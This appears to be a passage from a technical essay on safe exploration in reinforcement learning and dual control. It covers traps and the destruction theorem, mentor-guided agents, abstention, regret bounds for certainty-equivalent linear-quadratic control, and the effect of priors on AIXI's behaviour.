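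Theorists' algorithms reflect these assumptions. Kosoy notes that algorithms with guaranteed low regret across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration. Developers can let such an algorithm crash any number of times in a simulator. But Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations after deployment that its training did not cover, which is to be expected in an open-ended environment.

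### Why an eventually optimal agent tries everything

One response is to replace low regret with a weaker requirement, asymptotic optimality. Low regret requires an agent to do nearly as well as was possible from the start, so falling into a single trap can put it out of reach. Asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent eventually does as well as is possible from its current situation. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under an assumption about the environment, an agent guaranteed to meet even this weaker requirement will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

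Write V\*(h) for the highest value available after a history h, and V(h) for the value of the agent's own policy. Values run from 0 to 1, and a value of 1 means maximal reward at every step from then on. The requirement comes in two forms:

Strong: V\*(h) − V(h) approaches 0 as the history grows

Weak: the average of V\*(h) − V(h) over all steps so far approaches 0

Either kind of optimality must hold with probability 1 in every computable environment. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up approaches zero.

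In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced both definitions and acknowledged that an agent stuck in an inescapable "hell" satisfies them. They also proved that no deterministic policy can meet the strong form under any reasonable discounting. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed a randomised policy, called Inq, that does meet it. Their proof requires that the agent does not look further and further ahead as it ages. Randomness helps because an agent can explore with a probability that shrinks to zero, such as 1/t at step t, and still explore infinitely many times.

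The destruction theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, that no course of action has a value that approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often, but not at nearly every step from some point on. The assumption is mild, and the asymptotically optimal agents that theorists have constructed so far are destroyed even without it.

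The central step is a lemma that such an agent must try everything. If a recognisable situation recurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent will, infinitely many times, follow any given computable policy for any given number of steps starting from that situation. For a weakly optimal agent, the lemma also requires the situation to take up a positive share of all time steps.

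The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent passes a certain lever infinitely often but pulls it exactly 1,000 times.

1. Construct a second environment that matches the true one until pull number 1,001, and then gives maximal reward forever. If the true environment is computable, so is this one, and the agent must therefore become optimal in it too.
2. The agent never makes pull 1,001, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves in the same way.
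3. In the second environment, the best available value is 1 every time the agent passes the lever, because one more pull would secure it.
4. The agent's own policy has the same value in both environments. By the No Heaven assumption, that value stays below 1 by some fixed margin.
5. The gap between the two values therefore never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal after all.

The same argument rules out any other finite number of pulls, and induction on m extends it to longer sequences of actions.

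Suppose a situation keeps recurring in which a particular course of action would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent takes that course infinitely often. Its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which approaches zero as N grows. If ε is 1%, the chance is at most about 37% after 100 attempts and under 1% after 500. So, with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or such situations stop arising.

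Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world can lose every means of destroying itself only by losing most of its other abilities too, since even a pen gives a person such a means. The mathematics does not require this interpretation, because opportunities for destruction would also stop arising if people made the agent's surroundings permanently safe.

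The theorem is also a weak forecast for a particular machine, because it covers only the limit, which may be very far away. If an agent tries a dangerous action with probability 1/t at step t, and each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it, the agent has an 87% chance of surviving a million steps. Its chance of survival does not fall to half until nearly 10³⁰ steps.

This is a much stronger argument against adopting asymptotic optimality as a goal. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and worrying that he might miss a great deal by never finding out. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would eventually have to jump to find out.

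### What the Bayesian agent still lacks

The destruction theorem does not apply to the Bayesian agent of the previous section, because that agent is not asymptotically optimal and may decline to explore. Lattimore and Hutter credit Laurent Orseau with the proof that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found the result surprising because theorists had assumed that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation correctly. The theorem therefore rules out one kind of guarantee but does not refute the view that an open-ended world is a larger dual control problem.

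Heaven or Hell is harder to reconcile with that view. Suppose that an agent can earn 1/2 per step forever, or open a door that leads permanently either to a reward of 1 per step or to a reward of 0. If the agent assigns probability p to the good outcome, opening the door has an expected reward of p per step, so a Bayes-optimal agent opens it when p is above 1/2. An agent with p = 0.51 opens it at once and learns where it leads only when it can't go back, while an agent with p = 0.49 never opens it and so never receives the evidence that would correct its estimate.

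In ordinary dual control, the controller can recover from a poor starting estimate. In Case IV, its initial belief hardly mattered after one informative input. A designer can therefore begin with a rough guess and rely on the data, as long as the controller does not turn off. When the decisive trial is irreversible, the guess has to be good before the trial. The Bellman equation still applies, but the agent's own experiments no longer correct the beliefs used in it. This is a difference in kind, but it does not make the whole analogy fail.

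Irreversibility also affects which guarantee a designer should ask for. No agent can achieve low regret against the best policy in every possible world. Asymptotic optimality is achievable, but it requires the agent to try everything. Bayes-optimality is safe only if the prior gives the dangers enough weight. Cohen and colleagues suggest a fourth standard, that the agent should eventually do at least as well as some trusted benchmark. To meet this standard safely, the agent needs to learn about dangers from something other than its own accidents.

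### Keeping a way back

The agent's beliefs can provide this kind of information if they let it infer something about one place from what it sees in another. Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as being able to get home. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random moment. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that would then bring it back to its home state with probability at least δ, averaged over the worlds it considers possible. A novice helicopter pilot who stays low enough to land at any moment satisfies this for a high δ.

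The definition requires a single return policy for all the possible worlds. In one of the paper's examples, the way back from a certain state is up in one world and left in another, and the agent considers the two worlds equally likely. A way back exists in both worlds, but the agent doesn't know which direction to take, so entering that state is unsafe. The paper also shows that planning with the average of the possible worlds can make an unsafe policy look safe. Certainty equivalence, which somewhat reduces a controller's performance in an ordinary plant, can therefore leave an exploring agent unable to return.

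Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. This keeps their agent δ-safe at all times, but it may leave some safe places unexplored. The agent handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, and their tests included a simulated exploration of Martian terrain.

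The method works only if the agent can learn about a place before going there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also depends on this. Its simulated rover starts from a few locations it knows are safe and works outwards, taking only steps it has already established to be safe. In Heaven or Hell, the agent can learn nothing about the other states from the starting state, so this kind of agent would stay there.

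### Learning from a mentor

An agent that cannot see the dangers can learn about them from a person who already knows them. In Kosoy's scheme, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor and observe what the advisor does. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take an optimal action with at least some small probability ε. An advisor who avoids such actions but otherwise chooses at random can meet both conditions.

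The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the advisor's behaviour. It regularly draws one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent goes ahead, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. An earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presents an advisor as a way to avoid both traps and the opposite danger, "Bayesian paranoia", in which an agent is too cautious to explore.

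Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the agent's effective planning horizon, where γ is the discount factor. Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and that the number of times the agent delegates to its advisor grows no faster than about H^(1/4). For a horizon of 10,000 steps, H^(3/4) is 1,000 and H^(1/4) is 10, but the bounds multiply these by constants that increase with the number of hypotheses. Regret is measured against the optimal policy, so the agent can become much better than its advisor. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

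Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues built as an alternative to asymptotic optimality, has no such limits. The previous section described how it forms beliefs about its mentor's policy. When it exploits, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, and when it explores, it lets the mentor choose. The probability of deferring to the mentor is

β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · G(m, k)}

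where the sum runs over every length m of a period of mentoring and every k from 0 to m − 1. G(m, k) is the information that the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, and η is a constant. The information gained is a measure of how far the agent's beliefs about the world and the mentor would move. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1 over all m and k, so β is always a valid probability.

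Two results follow if the agent's horizon stays bounded. First, β approaches zero. If it exceeded some fixed positive level infinitely often, the agent would gain infinite information, but Mentee's prior contains only finite uncertainty. Second, Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, because Mentee's predictions become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's, so it would notice if the mentor's policy were better.

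Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid. Dispensers gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

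The mentor has an advantage over a supervisor who vetoes bad actions, because the mentor does not have to recognise danger. A person may never attempt some complicated and disastrous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, but might not see the harm if an agent proposed it. However, the guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that when Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and destroy itself.

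### When the agent never sees the same state twice

An agent in the open world must decide whether advice about one situation applies to another. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that a mentor and some similarity between situations are not enough to avoid catastrophe. In its example, the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, divided into many short sections. Each section has its own correct action, which the agent can't infer from the mentor's actions in other sections. The wrong action carries a small risk of catastrophe, which is highest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges.

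Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks far fewer than 10,000 questions. It has to guess in most sections, so it is wrong about half a million times. With the steepness of the risk set to 1, each error carries at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and half that on average. The agent's chance of surviving every round is then about 4 in a million, whereas the mentor would certainly survive. The paper proves, by adjusting the number of sections to the number of rounds, that any algorithm whose questions become rarer over time is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

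This problem can be avoided by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn from examples. A class that allows an independent choice in each of an ever-growing number of sections is too complex. Under this assumption, the total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's, not just the risk per round, approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. But that result covers only avoiding catastrophe and leaves open whether an agent could also earn high reward.

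Plaut and colleagues answered the question in 2025. They describe each state as a point in n dimensions and assume what they call local generalisation. If the agent in state s copies what the mentor did in state s′, the harm is at most a constant L times the distance between the states. For instance, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same treatment as a 3.1 mm spot.

The algorithm uses a standard learner to predict what the mentor would do, and the learner improves by querying the mentor at random times. Before acting on a prediction, the agent finds the nearest state in which it has seen the mentor take the predicted action. If that state is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action.

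The one-dimensional case shows how the parts combine. Take T = 100 million steps, and set all constants and logarithms to 1.

- The distance threshold is T^(−1/2), or 0.0001.
- The learner asks about T^(3/4), or 1 million, random questions. Unfamiliar states add about 10,000 more.
- With this many questions, the learner predicts the mentor's action wrongly about T^(1/4), or 100, times.
- Each error happens close to a state in which the action was right, so it does at most about 0.0001 of harm. The total risk of going irreversibly wrong is about 0.01.
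- Going wrong can forfeit the reward of every remaining step, so regret is at most about 0.01 × T, or 1 million.

The agent therefore asks on about 1% of steps and loses about 1% of the mentor's reward, and both shares shrink as T grows. In n dimensions, the number of questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and regret is of the same order times a logarithmic factor. The share of steps on which the agent asks is then of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), which falls very slowly when n is large.

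| Dimensions | Exponent of T | Share of steps with a question, T = 1 million | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

These figures are again calculated with the constants set to 1, although one of those constants grows exponentially with the dimension. They are upper bounds, so an agent that visits only a small part of its state space may do much better. Plaut and colleagues concede that the bounds grow almost in proportion to time when n is large, and suggest that data collected in advance could replace many of the questions.

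Their regret compares the rewards that the agent and the mentor earn on their separate paths, unlike the measure that treats an agent in Hell as a success. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. But because the mentor is now the benchmark, the guarantee extends only to the mentor's own level of reward, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the optimal policy with a mediocre advisor.

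Local generalisation is the most demanding assumption, because irreversible harm often begins at a threshold. Walking forward is safe one step from a cliff edge but fatal at the edge. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the state would place two such situations far apart. The agent does not need to know this description or the value of L. In effect, it no longer has to find out by trial which actions are fatal, but it needs accurate distances from familiar states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues note that building such a detector remains a major open problem.

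### When there is nobody to ask

Mentors are not always available, and there may be too many agents for each to have one. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) ask what an agent can achieve if its only safeguard is to decline to act. In each round, the agent sees an input x, a point in n dimensions, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always yields a reward of 0. Committing means following an existing policy, which yields a reward r(x) that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

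The distance ‖x‖ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. The policy works well on familiar inputs, so r(0) is positive. The reward r(x) is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about the reward it would have received by committing. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than one that commits exactly when r(x) is positive.

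Their first result is that blind exploration can have infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, whatever the input. Suppose that the inputs are independent draws from a distribution in which the average distance from the origin is infinite. This happens, for example, if the probability of a distance above R is 1/R for every R above 1. Let the reward for committing be

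r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖

This satisfies all the conditions. An agent that always commits in the first round earns 1 − L‖x‖, while abstaining would have earned 0, so its regret in that round is at least L‖x‖ − 1. The average distance is infinite, so the expected regret in that round is too. No later round can have negative regret, so the expected total is also infinite.

The proof depends on very unfamiliar inputs being common enough to make the average distance infinite. If the average is finite, so is the expected loss from one blind trial. But Liaw and Plaut note that the result also holds if the agent commits with some fixed probability, or waits a fixed number of rounds before its first trial. Both kinds of exploration are still blind because they ignore how unfamiliar the input is.

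The second result is that caution cannot always succeed either. Suppose that there are T rounds and that every input lies at distance T from the origin, with T greater than 1/L. Consider two possible reward functions:

r⁺(x) = 1

r⁻(x) = 1 − L‖x‖

Committing at distance T yields 1 under the first and 1 − LT, which is a loss, under the second. A fair coin decides which is true. The agent sees only zeros while it abstains, so nothing it does before its first commitment can depend on the coin. Let p be the probability that it ever commits.

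If the agent does commit, there is an even chance that r⁻ is true, and its regret is then at least LT − 1. If it never commits, there is an even chance that r⁺ is true, and it has missed a reward of 1 in each of T rounds. Averaged over the coin toss, its expected regret is therefore at least

p · (LT − 1)/2 + (1 − p) · T/2

A weighted average cannot be less than the smaller of its two parts, so the average regret is at least the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, for example, it is at least 499.5. Both quantities grow linearly with T, and the agent's regret under at least one of the two reward functions is at least the average, so no algorithm can guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than time.

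This is Heaven or Hell with a safe third option, which is to abstain. Abstaining protects the agent from ruin, but the agent can still miss something good forever. The construction, however, moves the inputs further away as the number of rounds increases. Liaw and Plaut have an algorithm that succeeds if the distribution of inputs stays fixed.

The algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin, divides it into small cubes and always abstains outside it. Inside, it commits in each cube until the evidence shows that this is harmful, and then abstains in that cube permanently. For a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8, so the loss from a single error is at most about 13.8L. The agent can recover from an error of that size over a million rounds, though perhaps not over a hundred. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret inside the region is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)), which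 also becomes closer to linear in T as n increases. Each input outside the region adds at most 1 to the regret. For the distribution in which a distance above R has probability 1/R, about 7% of the inputs over a million rounds fall outside the region.

### Permanent abstention and the turn-off

An agent that abstains forever resembles a cautious controller that has turned off, since in both, inaction preserves the uncertainty that led to it.

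Inside the trusted region, though, uncertainty has the opposite effect. The cautious law shrinks the input as the variance grows. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains in a cube only when

(average reward so far) + (margin for error) < 0

The margin is infinite before the first trial and then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials. The agent therefore always tries a cube it knows nothing about, and stops trying it only after enough bad results. This behavior is closer to that of the Bayesian agent that stops exploring after a failure than to the turn-off, which can happen before the controller has learned anything.

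Outside the region, the agent abstains without any evidence and never collects any. This has the structure of a turn-off, but the agent's caution is better justified. The cautious controller could have learned a good deal from a moderate input at a modest extra loss, whereas the agent can only commit or abstain. A single trial at distance ‖x‖ may lose L‖x‖ − 1, while abstaining gives up at most 1 per round.

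Some of this abstention is still unnecessary. The radius of the trusted region depends only on the number of rounds, so good results near the edge do not enlarge it. But if the agent has established that the reward at the edge is close to 1, Lipschitz continuity guarantees a positive reward for a distance of nearly 1/L beyond it. The agent could safely commit there, learn the rewards, and perhaps extend the region again, much as the simulated rover works outwards from safe ground. Liaw and Plaut mention such an extension as a possible improvement. It would not help in their second impossibility result, where every input is at distance T from the origin, so the agent never receives one close enough to start from.

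## The case that planned probing seldom pays even in a plant

The two arguments so far lead to different conclusions about probing outside a plant, but both depend on planned probing being worthwhile inside one. Control engineers have reasons to doubt that it is. Many working controllers act on their best estimates, update them from whatever data arrive, and perhaps add a little random noise to the input. If they do nearly as well as an optimal dual controller would, Feldbaum's theory describes a real effect that seldom matters, and there is less of an analogy to extend to open-ended worlds.

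*Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* (Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah, 2025) notes that certainty equivalence typically succeeds in "simple" environments, such as deterministic ones with few states and actions and immediate feedback. In one of its case studies, a learning algorithm adjusted the controller's linear model after each episode to raise the reward. Averaged over 100 runs, performance approached the optimum while the model's coefficients moved further from the true ones. Better control therefore does not always require a more accurate model, and a probe that improves only the model is wasted.

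### Accidental learning

A controller often learns enough from inputs chosen only to steer the plant. In five of Bar-Shalom and Tse's seven cases, a method that ignores future learning came within half a percent of the lowest cost.

Disturbances do much of the work. They push the state away from its target, the controller responds, and the response shows how the plant reacts to an input. But some ignorance can survive any amount of such data. Take a plant with two unknown numbers, a and b:

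x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

Here w is a random disturbance with variance 1. If the controller always applies u = −k·x, the plant becomes

x(t+1) = (a − bk)·x(t) + w(t)

The data reveal a − bk, but never a and b separately.

Suppose the cost of each period is x² + u², and the controller estimates that a = 1 and b = 1. The best k for those values is 0.618, so the controller predicts that each deviation will shrink to 0.382 of its size by the next period, apart from new disturbances. The true values are a = 1.309 and b = 1.5, but the deviation still shrinks to 0.382 of its size, because 1.309 − 1.5 × 0.618 = 0.382. The results match the prediction, so the controller never learns that the gain b is 50% higher than its estimate.

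The best k for the true plant is 0.683, so the controller keeps using the wrong k. Yet its average cost is 1.618 per period, only 1.4% above the minimum of 1.596. It has stopped learning, like a controller that has turned off, but it still acts strongly. It would correct an error that changed a − bk, because such an error would show up in the data.

An input can also change what a controller learns without changing the expected future cost. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) finds that certainty equivalence can then remain optimal for a single step of the Bellman recursion, even when the classical conditions for it fail. The paper also splits a general future-cost function into a part whose expected value does not depend on the current input and a part that gives the controller a reason to probe.

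### Regret in the linear-quadratic problem

The most precise results concern the linear-quadratic regulator, which extends this example to many states and inputs:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

The state x is a list of d_x numbers, the input u is a list of d_u numbers, and the matrices A and B are unknown. The cost of each step is a known quadratic function of x and u. A controller that knew A and B would apply u = K\*·x for a fixed matrix K\*, and its long-run average cost would be J\*. The regret of a learning controller over T steps is

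Regret(T) = (total cost over T steps) − T·J\*

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, asked how much a controller loses by treating its estimates as the truth. If the errors in A and B are at most ε, and ε is small enough, its average cost J satisfies

J − J\* ≤ C·ε²

where C depends on the plant. Halving the error therefore cuts the guaranteed loss to a quarter. An earlier method by Sarah Dean and colleagues, which explicitly allowed for uncertainty, had a guarantee that shrank only in proportion to ε.

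The square appears because K\* minimises the cost, and near a minimum the cost curve is almost flat. With one state and one input, the loss is exactly

J − J\* = S·(r + b²P)·(k − k\*)²

S is the long-run variance of the state, r is the penalty on the squared input, and P is the weight on the squared state in the optimal controller's future cost. In the example above, the expression comes to 1.17 × 4.59 × 0.0645², or about 0.022 per step.

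That loss is small, but it never ends. Over a million steps it adds up to about 22,000, so the controller does need to deviate from its rule at some point. The simplest way is to add random noise with variance σ² to every input. Leaving out constants, Mania and colleagues weigh up two effects:

1. The noise itself adds about σ² to the cost of each step, or T·σ² in total.
2. After T steps, the squared error in the estimates is about 1/(σ²T). The loss per step is of the same size, so over T steps it comes to about 1/σ².

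The sum T·σ² + 1/σ² is smallest when σ² = 1/√T, which gives a regret of 2√T. For a million steps, the noise variance is 0.001 and the regret is about 2,000. If the loss were proportional to ε instead, the same calculation would give a regret that grows as T^(2/3) and is about 20,000 for a million steps.

A cleverer controller might still do much better, and some researchers had conjectured that regret could grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that it can't. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the plant, the best achievable regret is

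√(d_u² · d_x · T)

For every algorithm and every sufficiently well-behaved plant, the algorithm's regret is at least this large on some nearby plant. Certainty equivalence with random noise achieves the same growth, plus a term of order d_x² that matters less as T increases. The controller works in stages, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each stage it re-estimates A and B, then applies the certainty-equivalent input plus noise that gets weaker from stage to stage.

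Disturbances again supply most of the information. With ten state variables and two inputs, A and B contain 120 unknown numbers. Even without added noise, the disturbances quickly reveal the 100 entries of A + BK, the matrix that describes the plant under its current controller. Only the remaining 20 directions need probing, and small random inputs are enough because a linear plant responds to small and large inputs in the same proportions, the effect of each input dies away in a stabilised plant, and any errors left in the estimates enter the cost only as squares.

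These results compare random with planned probing, and they don't show that probing is unnecessary. They also concern growth over long periods, so a planned probe could still lower the constants or help a controller that has only a few steps. But even in Bar-Shalom and Tse's fourth case, where four methods turned off, a push of the right size in a random direction would have worked as well as a planned one.

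The controller also needs a good start. Mania and colleagues note that certainty equivalence needs a much smaller estimation error than Dean's method before it is guaranteed to stabilise the plant, so allowing for uncertainty still helps when uncertainty is moderate. Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm has to begin with a controller that already stabilises the plant. Fisher and Annaswamy (2025), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, point out that finding one requires either a plant that is stable when left alone or very good prior knowledge. Their own method stabilises a certain class of plants without such a controller or any added excitation, then uses sine waves to learn, and its regret bound is comparable with earlier ones. But the method needs known limits on the unknown parameters, and in a common special case it needs the sign of every input's gain, which the controller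 in the fourth case did not know.

### Linear plants that are hard to learn

The constants left out of these bounds can be enormous. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) studies plants with fewer inputs than states, where an input reaches some states only through others. In one example, the input drives the state at one end of a chain of n states, and each state passes a fraction μ of its value to the next. The state at the far end accumulates disturbances, and the controller can correct it only through the final link, whose sign it doesn't know. If the controller assumes the wrong sign, every correction increases the error in that state.

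If μ is one half and the chain has ten states, an input is 512 times weaker by the time it arrives at the final link. The disturbances enter only beyond that link, so there is no accidental learning about it either. For a wider class of such plants, Tsiamis and colleagues proved that stabilising the plant with a failure probability of at most δ requires

N·σ_u² ≥ ½ · (1/μ)^(2κ−2) · ((1−μ)/μ)² · log(1/(3δ))

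N is the number of samples, σ_u² is the largest average squared input allowed, and κ is the number of steps the inputs need to move the state in every direction. In the chain, κ equals n. With μ = ½, σ_u² = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, a chain with five states requires at least 243 samples, one with ten requires at least about 249,000, and one with twenty requires at least about 260 billion.

Regret can grow just as fast for the opposite reason. In a chain where each state adds up the values of the one before, small inputs build up into large movements, so any exploration is expensive. For the worst plants in the class, regret eventually exceeds √T multiplied by

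2^((κ−1)/2) / (4√n)

With κ = 40 and n = 41, this factor is about 29,000. Regret still grows with the square root of time, but that growth rate is little help to the plant's operators when the factor is this large.

The bounds apply to every method, however carefully it designs its inputs, so planning can't remove the exponential growth. Tsiamis and colleagues also show that, with random inputs, the number of samples needed to stabilise the plant grows at most exponentially with κ. Planning may still greatly reduce the number of samples needed to learn a particular plant.

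### Probes designed for a task

Targeted exploration is meant to achieve that saving. In *Sequential learning and control*, Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2023) design the probe and the later controller together. They start with an estimate of the plant and a limit on its error. The probe is a sum of sine waves, and an optimisation program chooses the amplitudes that use the least energy while still guaranteeing a required level of performance afterwards. The controller then adjusts automatically to the new estimate.

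They tested the method on a hard-to-learn four-state chain. Random inputs with the same energy produced about a tenth as much information about the state furthest from the input as the method's inputs did, and the amount varied widely from run to run. Before any exploration, a robust controller could guarantee a mean squared state of at most 9.3 times the disturbance variance. Exploration lowered this bound to about 8.1, while a controller with the true model would achieve 7.0. More energy did not lower the bound further, partly because the design is conservative.

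But the tenfold advantage is in information, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues did not report how much worse the final controller would be after random probing. The design also becomes more conservative when the initial estimate is poor, which is when learning matters most. *Robust targeted exploration for systems with non-stochastic disturbances* (2024) drops the assumption that disturbances are random and requires only a limit on their total energy, but it has the same weakness.

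Recent work on predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead, includes a direct comparison with passive learning. Aoki, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, simulated a vehicle driving over mixed terrain. The controller has a map of the slopes and terrain types, but must learn how each makes the vehicle slide and turn. It samples many possible routes and asks how much an observation at an early point p would reduce its uncertainty at a later point q on the same route:

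reduction = (covariance of p and q)² / (variance at p + measurement noise)

If both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.8 and the noise is 0.1, the observation removes 58% of the uncertainty at q. If the covariance is only 0.1, the observation removes less than 1%. The controller gives more weight to this reduction in uncertainty on routes that already look good for reaching the goal, and repeats the calculation 20 times a second.

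Probing for task-relevant information raised the share of runs that reached the goal by 19.3 percentage points over passive learning when the model was updated frequently, and by 27.4 points when it was updated infrequently. It also beat methods that looked for information regardless of the task. These gains are large, and they come from a plant where accidental learning is weak. The vehicle's response is nonlinear, so data from one stretch of ground may be little help in predicting its response on the next, and a passive learner discovers difficult terrain only once it is on it.

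The benefit of probing is harder to isolate in other recent papers. In *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026), a learning controller ran a simulated district heating system for €7,207.62 a day, compared with €7,458.89 for a conventional set of rules and €7,199.90 for a controller that knew the system perfectly. Most of the saving over the rules comes from planning ahead to store heat when electricity is cheap. The paper has no passive learner for comparison, so we can't tell how much the active learning contributed, but even perfect knowledge would save only another €7.72 a day.

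*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) reports lower mission costs than a conservative baseline, but that baseline is not a passive learner. Both this paper and its successor, *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026), leave for future work how much a given reduction in uncertainty lowers the cost. *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) has the user choose a measure of information for the controller to maximise within safe limits, a choice that Feldbaum's controller did not need.

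### What makes random probing cheap

Random probing does well in the linear-quadratic problem because the plant has several properties that help, few of which hold in an open-ended environment. One is that A and B are the same everywhere, so the effect of a small input near the target shows what a large one would do far away. A software agent that edits one file learns almost nothing about the effects of deleting a database. The off-road vehicle is somewhere in between, since similar slopes have similar effects.

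Mistakes can also do more harm for an agent than for a controller. Near the best K, the loss grows only with the square of the error, so a slightly wrong K does almost no harm. But an agent often has to choose between separate options, such as two tools or two recipients for a message, and the wrong one may lose the whole value of the task.

Useful results may also require a long sequence of correct actions. Simchowitz and Foster note that random exploration of the kind that is optimal in their problem can take exponentially long in general reinforcement learning. If a reward appears only after 20 correct choices in a row between two options, choosing at random reaches it about once in a million attempts. In a well-connected linear plant, by contrast, every random input gives the controller some information.

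Open-ended environments supply plenty of disturbances, but an agent learns from them mostly about the actions it already takes. If it never opens a tool, ordinary variation in its work won't show what the tool does. An agent may also lack anything like the stabilising controller that makes random inputs safe in a plant, especially in environments with traps.

Some parts of an open-ended world come close to these conditions. A programming agent that works on a copy of a project, with automatic tests and a way to undo every change, can safely try things at random when there are only a few options, so planned probing may add little. Elsewhere, the results for linear plants give no reason to expect that random probing will be enough, and the agent has to judge which experiments are worth running with a much poorer model than any of these controllers had.

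## Whether an agent's hypotheses can include the true world

An agent values an experiment by what it expects to learn, which depends on the worlds it considers possible. Bar-Shalom and Tse's controller considered only the possible values of one number, and the true value was always among them. An agent in an open-ended world can consider every world that a program could compute, as AIXI does. Its list of hypotheses is then infinite, and its behaviour depends on how it weights them. It can also consider only the worlds it has the memory and computing power to represent, but then the true world is probably missing. An open-ended world is a larger dual control problem only if one of these lists serves the agent about as well as the controller's list did.

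### An infinite list with the wrong weights

In pure prediction, a poor prior does limited harm, even when the list of hypotheses is infinite. AIXI's prior favours short programs, so it depends on the programming language in which they are written. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when the task is to predict a deterministic sequence, changing the language changes the total number of errors only by a constant. But they prove that a bad prior can determine AIXI's actions indefinitely.

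Leike and Hutter's main example is the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy π, such as always pulling the left of two levers. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Let ξ be the average of all computable worlds under some ordinary prior, treated as a single world. They add a punishing world, ν, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the agent first departs from π. The dogmatic prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. These weights add up to less than 1, but only their ratio matters.

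1. While the agent obeys π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, and the posterior probability of ν stays at (1/2) / (1/2 + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε).
2. Departing from π earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true. Its value is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
3. Obeying has the same value in both worlds. If that value is above ε, obeying is the only optimal action.

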